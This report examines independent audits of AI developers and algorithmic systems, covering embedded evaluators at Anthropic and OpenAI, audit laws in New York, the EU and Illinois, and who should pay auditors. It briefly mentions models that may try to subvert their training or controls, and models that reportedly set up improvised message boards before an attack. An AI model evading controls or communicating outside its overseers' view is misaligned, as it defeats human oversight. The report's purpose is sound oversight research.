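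METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a team of six with company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share almost anything with the team except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each redaction was justified. Anthropic gives other evaluators less, and those at the lowest of its three levels, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

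On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes terms for all four.

| Reviewer | Task at OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Investigate whether models try to subvert their training or the controls on them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
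| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no public results on internal-only models |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

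Goodfire's work looks more like help with OpenAI's own testing than an independent review, because OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. The other three projects give outsiders access to unreleased models and internal test results that ordinary customers never see.

Critics say that this falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team may talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or the team proves it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mother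 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms cited in the article come from the assessors' announcements.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It may do so, since Transluce and OpenAI already intend to conduct a second, broader assessment in early 2027. For now, the critics are right about the access. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An outsider with an employee's access would be well placed to check this.

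In early December, the first reports from the OpenAI projects were not yet due. Even if both teams started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end on 28 December and Apollo's four months in mid-March. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but its list of publications doesn't show whether the embedded team wrote them.

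### Money and people

METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is a lot for a non-profit evaluator but little compared with what the companies it examines can spend. According to a news report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 70 times as much. Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a petition to slow AI development were 8–10% of all employees at the leading AI companies, which would put those companies' combined workforce at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

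Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and would leave some things unreviewed. He is right if "audit" means examining everything. Six people can still investigate a few well-chosen questions thoroughly, provided they report which areas they didn't review.

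Computing costs also limit reviews. The Hugging Face review used about $67,000 of free credits a day. At that rate, 250 working days at one company would cost nearly $17 million, almost a quarter of what METR had raised. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it relies on the companies for access and computing, which could still give them influence over its reviews. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model, and neither donations nor free credits guarantee one.

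### Would embedded reviewers shorten audit gaps?

Most reviews so far have followed the companies' release dates. METR's list of model evaluations includes Claude 3.7 in April 2025 but no later Anthropic model until Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. During those 17 months, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports, so the gap was in METR's model testing, not in all outside scrutiny.

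Reviews at regular intervals would help prevent long gaps between audits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR designed the exercise to recur whether or not anyone releases a model, and its website lists a second round from August to October. But the companies decided which non-public facts from the first round METR could disclose.

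Embedded reviewers could shorten the gap further, because they are present when a company changes a model or discovers an incident. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that since at least May, models had tended to set up improvised message boards. If those researchers knew this at the time, a reviewer who could talk to them freely might have learned of it two months before the attack, while a reviewer limited to approved staff and a single training run might not have.

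Embedded reviewers shorten the gap between audits only for what they examine, and only while they stay. When Apollo's four months end, a new gap begins. The hospital with the referral system would benefit even less, because an embedded team might tell it that the developer had changed the model but wouldn't test the hospital's own set-up.

The main objection to embedding reviewers in a company is that a long stay erodes their independence. After years of sharing an office with the staff, reviewers may come to see the company's problems as the staff do, or hope to work there. No embedded team has been at an AI company long enough to test this. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack felt pressure to protect the relationship after only six days on site, but that was because they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders. A permanent right of access, which no company could withdraw after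 a critical report, would reduce that pressure even if reviewers stayed longer.

Familiarity needs a different remedy. Krell notes that bank supervisors rotate the examiners they station in large banks, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But newcomers take time to understand a company's systems, and Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their account after each return visit. A team of six could compromise by replacing two people each year, so that nobody stays longer than three years and four people always know the systems already.

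## Audit mandates, auditor independence and what they have delivered

Embedded reviewers can stay at Anthropic and OpenAI only while the companies keep their voluntary pledges. Lawmakers can instead require audits and limit the time between them. The rules below differ in who conducts the audits and what would trigger an early one.

| Rule | How often | Who reviews | What they examine | What prompts an earlier review |
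|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023 | Yearly, while the tool is in use | An independent auditor | How often a hiring tool favours each sex and racial group | Nothing |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least yearly | An independent auditor hired by the platform | Whether the largest platforms and search engines meet their duties under the act | Some breaches lead to an extra audit of the remedy |
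| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Continuous monitoring after sale | Mostly the developer | Performance and compliance throughout the system's life | A substantial modification requires a new assessment |
| US bank guidance, 2011 version | At least yearly | People who neither built nor use the model, including bank staff | Whether the model works as intended and earlier checks still suffice | Material changes to the model |
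| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Nothing, though a new or substantially modified model requires a report from the developer |
| California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025 | No interval | – | A public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct | – |

Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. Similar laws in California and New York don't require them (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the requirement takes effect (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI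 Safety Law*, 2026). According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a first violation of the act carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

The EU AI Act relies more on developers. Most will assess their own high-risk systems before sale, then collect data on how those systems perform. These duties have not yet taken effect. If the hospital's referral system counted as high-risk, its developer would have to monitor it, but the board wouldn't necessarily get the results of an outside test.

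The US bank guidance, SR 11-7, never required outside reviewers, and regulators have since relaxed its yearly review interval. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told community banks that they need not validate their models every year.

### Counting audits in New York City

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement about whom to hire or promote. The auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, the lowest ratio that passes the four-fifths rule. PwC also applied this rule to DUO's home visits. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law doesn't prohibit them from using a tool with a low ratio.

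In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for published audits at 391 employers. They found audit reports at 18 (5%) and the required notices to candidates at 13 (3%). The study couldn't establish that employers were ignoring the law, though later news coverage treated low numbers like these as evidence that they were. Some employers might not use an automated hiring tool, or might use one only as a minor factor in decisions, which puts it outside the law. Others might still have been looking for an auditor, sent their notices by email, or posted a report on a page the students didn't find.

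A less innocent explanation is that an employer may have commissioned an audit and kept an unfavourable result to itself, because publishing it could invite a discrimination lawsuit. Local Law 144 carries fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a lawsuit could cost much more. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others break the law.

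For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting the published reports, and by early November 2024 they had 44, containing 116 audits. They found a 2024 successor for 13 of 25 reports from 2023. For the other 12, the employer or vendor may have missed the yearly deadline, stopped using the tool or moved the report.

New reports also didn't always contain new evidence. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, so their evidence was a year older even though the audits were recent. Employers or auditors often posted the new report at the same web address as the previous one, overwriting it. Since the reports often didn't identify the tool's version, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether a change in a ratio reflected a change in the tool. New York City's law therefore required yearly audits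 but didn't provide the baselines needed to compare them.

Most reports also lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which can matter more than the published ratio. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants gave no details. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

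In the example above, 40 of 100 women were selected. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the 50 were selected, to 60%, if all were. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. The share was 28% if the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Many reports that seemed reassuring couldn't rule out discrimination, though neither figure shows that the tools discriminated.

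A few audits revealed even less because they used test data instead of real applications. In one, the auditor apparently generated the applicants' scores at random. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants.

### What the State Comptroller found

New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces the city's AI hiring law mainly by responding to complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

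The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential breaches, though companies might have a good answer to some of them. The difference suggests that the department found so few problems mostly because of how it reviewed the audits. DLA Piper reports that the department's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

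As with the hospital's missed referrals, a low number of complaints means little if most complaints would not get through. Rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, and anyone who did call had about a one-in-four chance of reaching the right department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

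### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that the platform pays for the audit and that the auditor gives a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion on each duty.

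KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first round with the second, which covered 23 services.

| Opinion on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The figures suggest steady improvement, some of it probably real. Negative opinions on the duty to explain to users why their content was restricted, for example, fell from 26% to 5%. But each column adds to 100%, so the table evidently leaves out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The second round also included four services that had not been audited before. KPMG is one of the main auditors under the act, so it is partly describing its own results.

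The overall opinions look far worse, with 19 of the 23 services receiving a negative opinion in the second round. A single failed duty can be enough for a negative opinion, so a platform with one late notice can receive the same result as one with serious failings. Auditors also treated similar situations differently. The social network X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of European Commission investigations, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

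Auditors found the most fault where they could check a simple fact. In the second round, 43% of opinions were negative on whether platforms promptly told people what they had decided about reported content and how to appeal. No opinion was negative on the duties concerning recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. This is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves, because an auditor could confirm that a platform had published the main factors its algorithm uses without judging what the algorithm does to users. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY's first-round report on YouTube gave no assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and that reports by other large accountancy firms contained similar statements.

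EY and Meta also agreed that Meta would be responsible for interpreting unclear terms in the law. Facebook, for instance, took "timely" decisions on complaints to mean decisions within 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY questioned such a definition for Facebook. The reports do at least make the definitions public, so regulators can challenge them. But regulators need the platforms' transparency data to do so, and *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found significant difficulties in how auditors of the nineteen services verified that data.

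### When auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and TikTok's auditor reached none on six. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that auditors withheld opinions on the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as damage to public health or elections, at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In the second round, auditors declined to conclude on each of these duties at 17% or 18% of the services. Across all duties, Zalando, Facebook and Instagram had the highest shares without a conclusion, at 17% to 20%.

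Zalando's auditors said they lacked sufficient evidence. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors withheld an opinion mainly because the Commission was investigating. An industry group of accountancy firms had advised its members that they should often do so in such cases, because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Albert thinks the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

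A disclaimer for lack of evidence is hard to justify here. EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully, and Holznagel points out that the act contains no exception for duties under investigation. Another body may always know something an auditor doesn't. An auditor could report what it found and note that the Commission's evidence might change the conclusion.

FTI Consulting audited X in the first round and gave negative opinions on two risk duties despite the Commission's investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO belonged to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation.

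Albert interprets this as X replacing an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. X's motive is unproven, and changing auditors can protect independence, which is why other EU audit rules require it. But of the nineteen services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The law lets a company replace a critical auditor after a single year, which could discourage other auditors from criticizing their clients.

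### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies can't choose their auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must commission a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They left about half of the plants under the usual system and made four changes for the rest:

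1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile.

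Because the plants were randomly assigned, the experiment is strong evidence that the new system worked. But it can't fully separate the effects of the four changes, so it doesn't show that a central pool would help without repeated measurements. If no one repeated the measurements, a dishonest auditor could take the fixed fee and invent the readings.

New York City's bias audits resemble Gujarat's in several ways. They cover many employers, the calculation is fairly simple, and there is a temptation to report ratios just above 0.8. The city could assign auditors at random and have a second team recalculate a fifth of the ratios from the original applications. But the Gujarat regulator could penalise or even close a plant that exceeded the limits, whereas Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias. More honest audits might therefore change employers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

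The lesson is harder to apply to the most capable AI models. Few teams can examine them, and random assignment could send biologists to test a model's ability to write malware. Repeating an audit is also harder, because a second reviewer needs the same model snapshot and settings, whereas engineers can return to a chimney. Auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, while the platform auditors mostly left questions unanswered. Random assignment would have stopped X from choosing FTI's replacement, but it wouldn't have made BDO willing to give an opinion.

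### Who should pay AI auditors

In most existing schemes, the audited company pays the auditor, and Illinois is about to adopt the same arrangement for AI developers. This arrangement is simple, costs taxpayers nothing and lets the company choose an auditor with the right skills. But it also gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient so that it wins the next contract. A ban on financial interests in the developer, like the one in Illinois, stops auditors from owning its shares but doesn't remove this incentive.

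Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million when they wrote. That would easily cover a review at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level. Assessors would move to another company after a set period and could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

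Competitors that pool money may breach antitrust law, so Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund. The companies could still influence the fund together, which is harder to prevent. The proposal would start with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. A fund that depends on voluntary contributions also has to keep its contributors. A compulsory levy would be safer because no company could stop contributing after a critical report.

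Philanthropists can fund assessors without having a commercial interest in the result, and they provide most of METR's funding. Koivula and Tlaie consider this money too unpredictable and small to support an industry of assessors. Donors may also prefer to fund work on dramatic risks rather than routine questions, such as how often a system misses urgent referrals.

Governments could pay the auditors from taxes or charge developers a fee. Illinois already requires large developers to pay fees when they file disclosure statements, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so collecting a fee would be practical. But officials who choose the auditors may favour the cheapest, or avoid conclusions that would embarrass a government that uses the model being audited.

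Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have reason to want accurate reviews. They could offer lower premiums to developers with a good independent review. This works only if developers expect to pay for the harm they cause, which is why Koivula and Tlaie also want clear liability laws. Insurers have little data on severe AI failures, and one failure could affect thousands of customers at once.

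The buyers could also pay, as in the earlier example of 400 hospitals that split the cost of an audit. They want to know whether the system works, so their interests are closer to the patients'. However, each hospital would benefit from the audit even if it paid nothing, and the group would still need the developer's permission to look inside the system.

Whoever pays, someone has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. In Gujarat, repeated measurements provided a similar check on auditors, and the Comptroller's re-examination of 32 New York audits shows how easily an outsider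 can find problems, even in published documents. For AI, the best starting point is therefore a compulsory levy, an independent body that assigns auditors from a qualified list, and a second team that repeats a random sample of their tests. No one has tried this combination on AI audits.

### A yearly audit of a system that changes monthly

A yearly audit can't keep a description of behaviour current if the behaviour changes every month. If material changes arrive at random *r* times a year, the average share of the year during which the system is still the one the auditor examined is

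(1 − exp(−*r*))/*r*.

At 12 material changes a year, the share is 8%, or about 30 days. If only one monthly update in twelve is material, the share rises to 63%, or seven and a half months. A fixed date doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the law would need some other way to do so.

Audits based on past records add a further delay. Suppose an auditor uses a hiring tool's records from 2025 and publishes the result in January 2026. When the next audit is due in January 2027, those records are between 12 and 24 months old. If the vendor updated the tool every month, the employer would be relying on results from versions 12 to 24 updates behind the current one.

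A yearly audit is much better suited to checking how a company handles changes. The auditor can ask whether staff tested each of the year's 12 updates before release, kept the old snapshots and acted on bad results. With so few updates, the auditor can read all 12 records and repeat a few of the tests. If the company had falsified the results for four updates, repeating the tests for three updates chosen at random would have a 75% chance of uncovering at least one falsified result, but the chance would be only 25% if the company had falsified the results for one.

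The Illinois audit could work this way because it covers compliance and internal controls. The developer would still need to test its model after every update, so a lot will depend on the safety framework that each Illinois developer must write and follow. If a developer commits to testing only "significant" updates and decides for itself which ones are significant, the auditor may end up confirming the developer's own definition, as EY did with Facebook's 72 hours.
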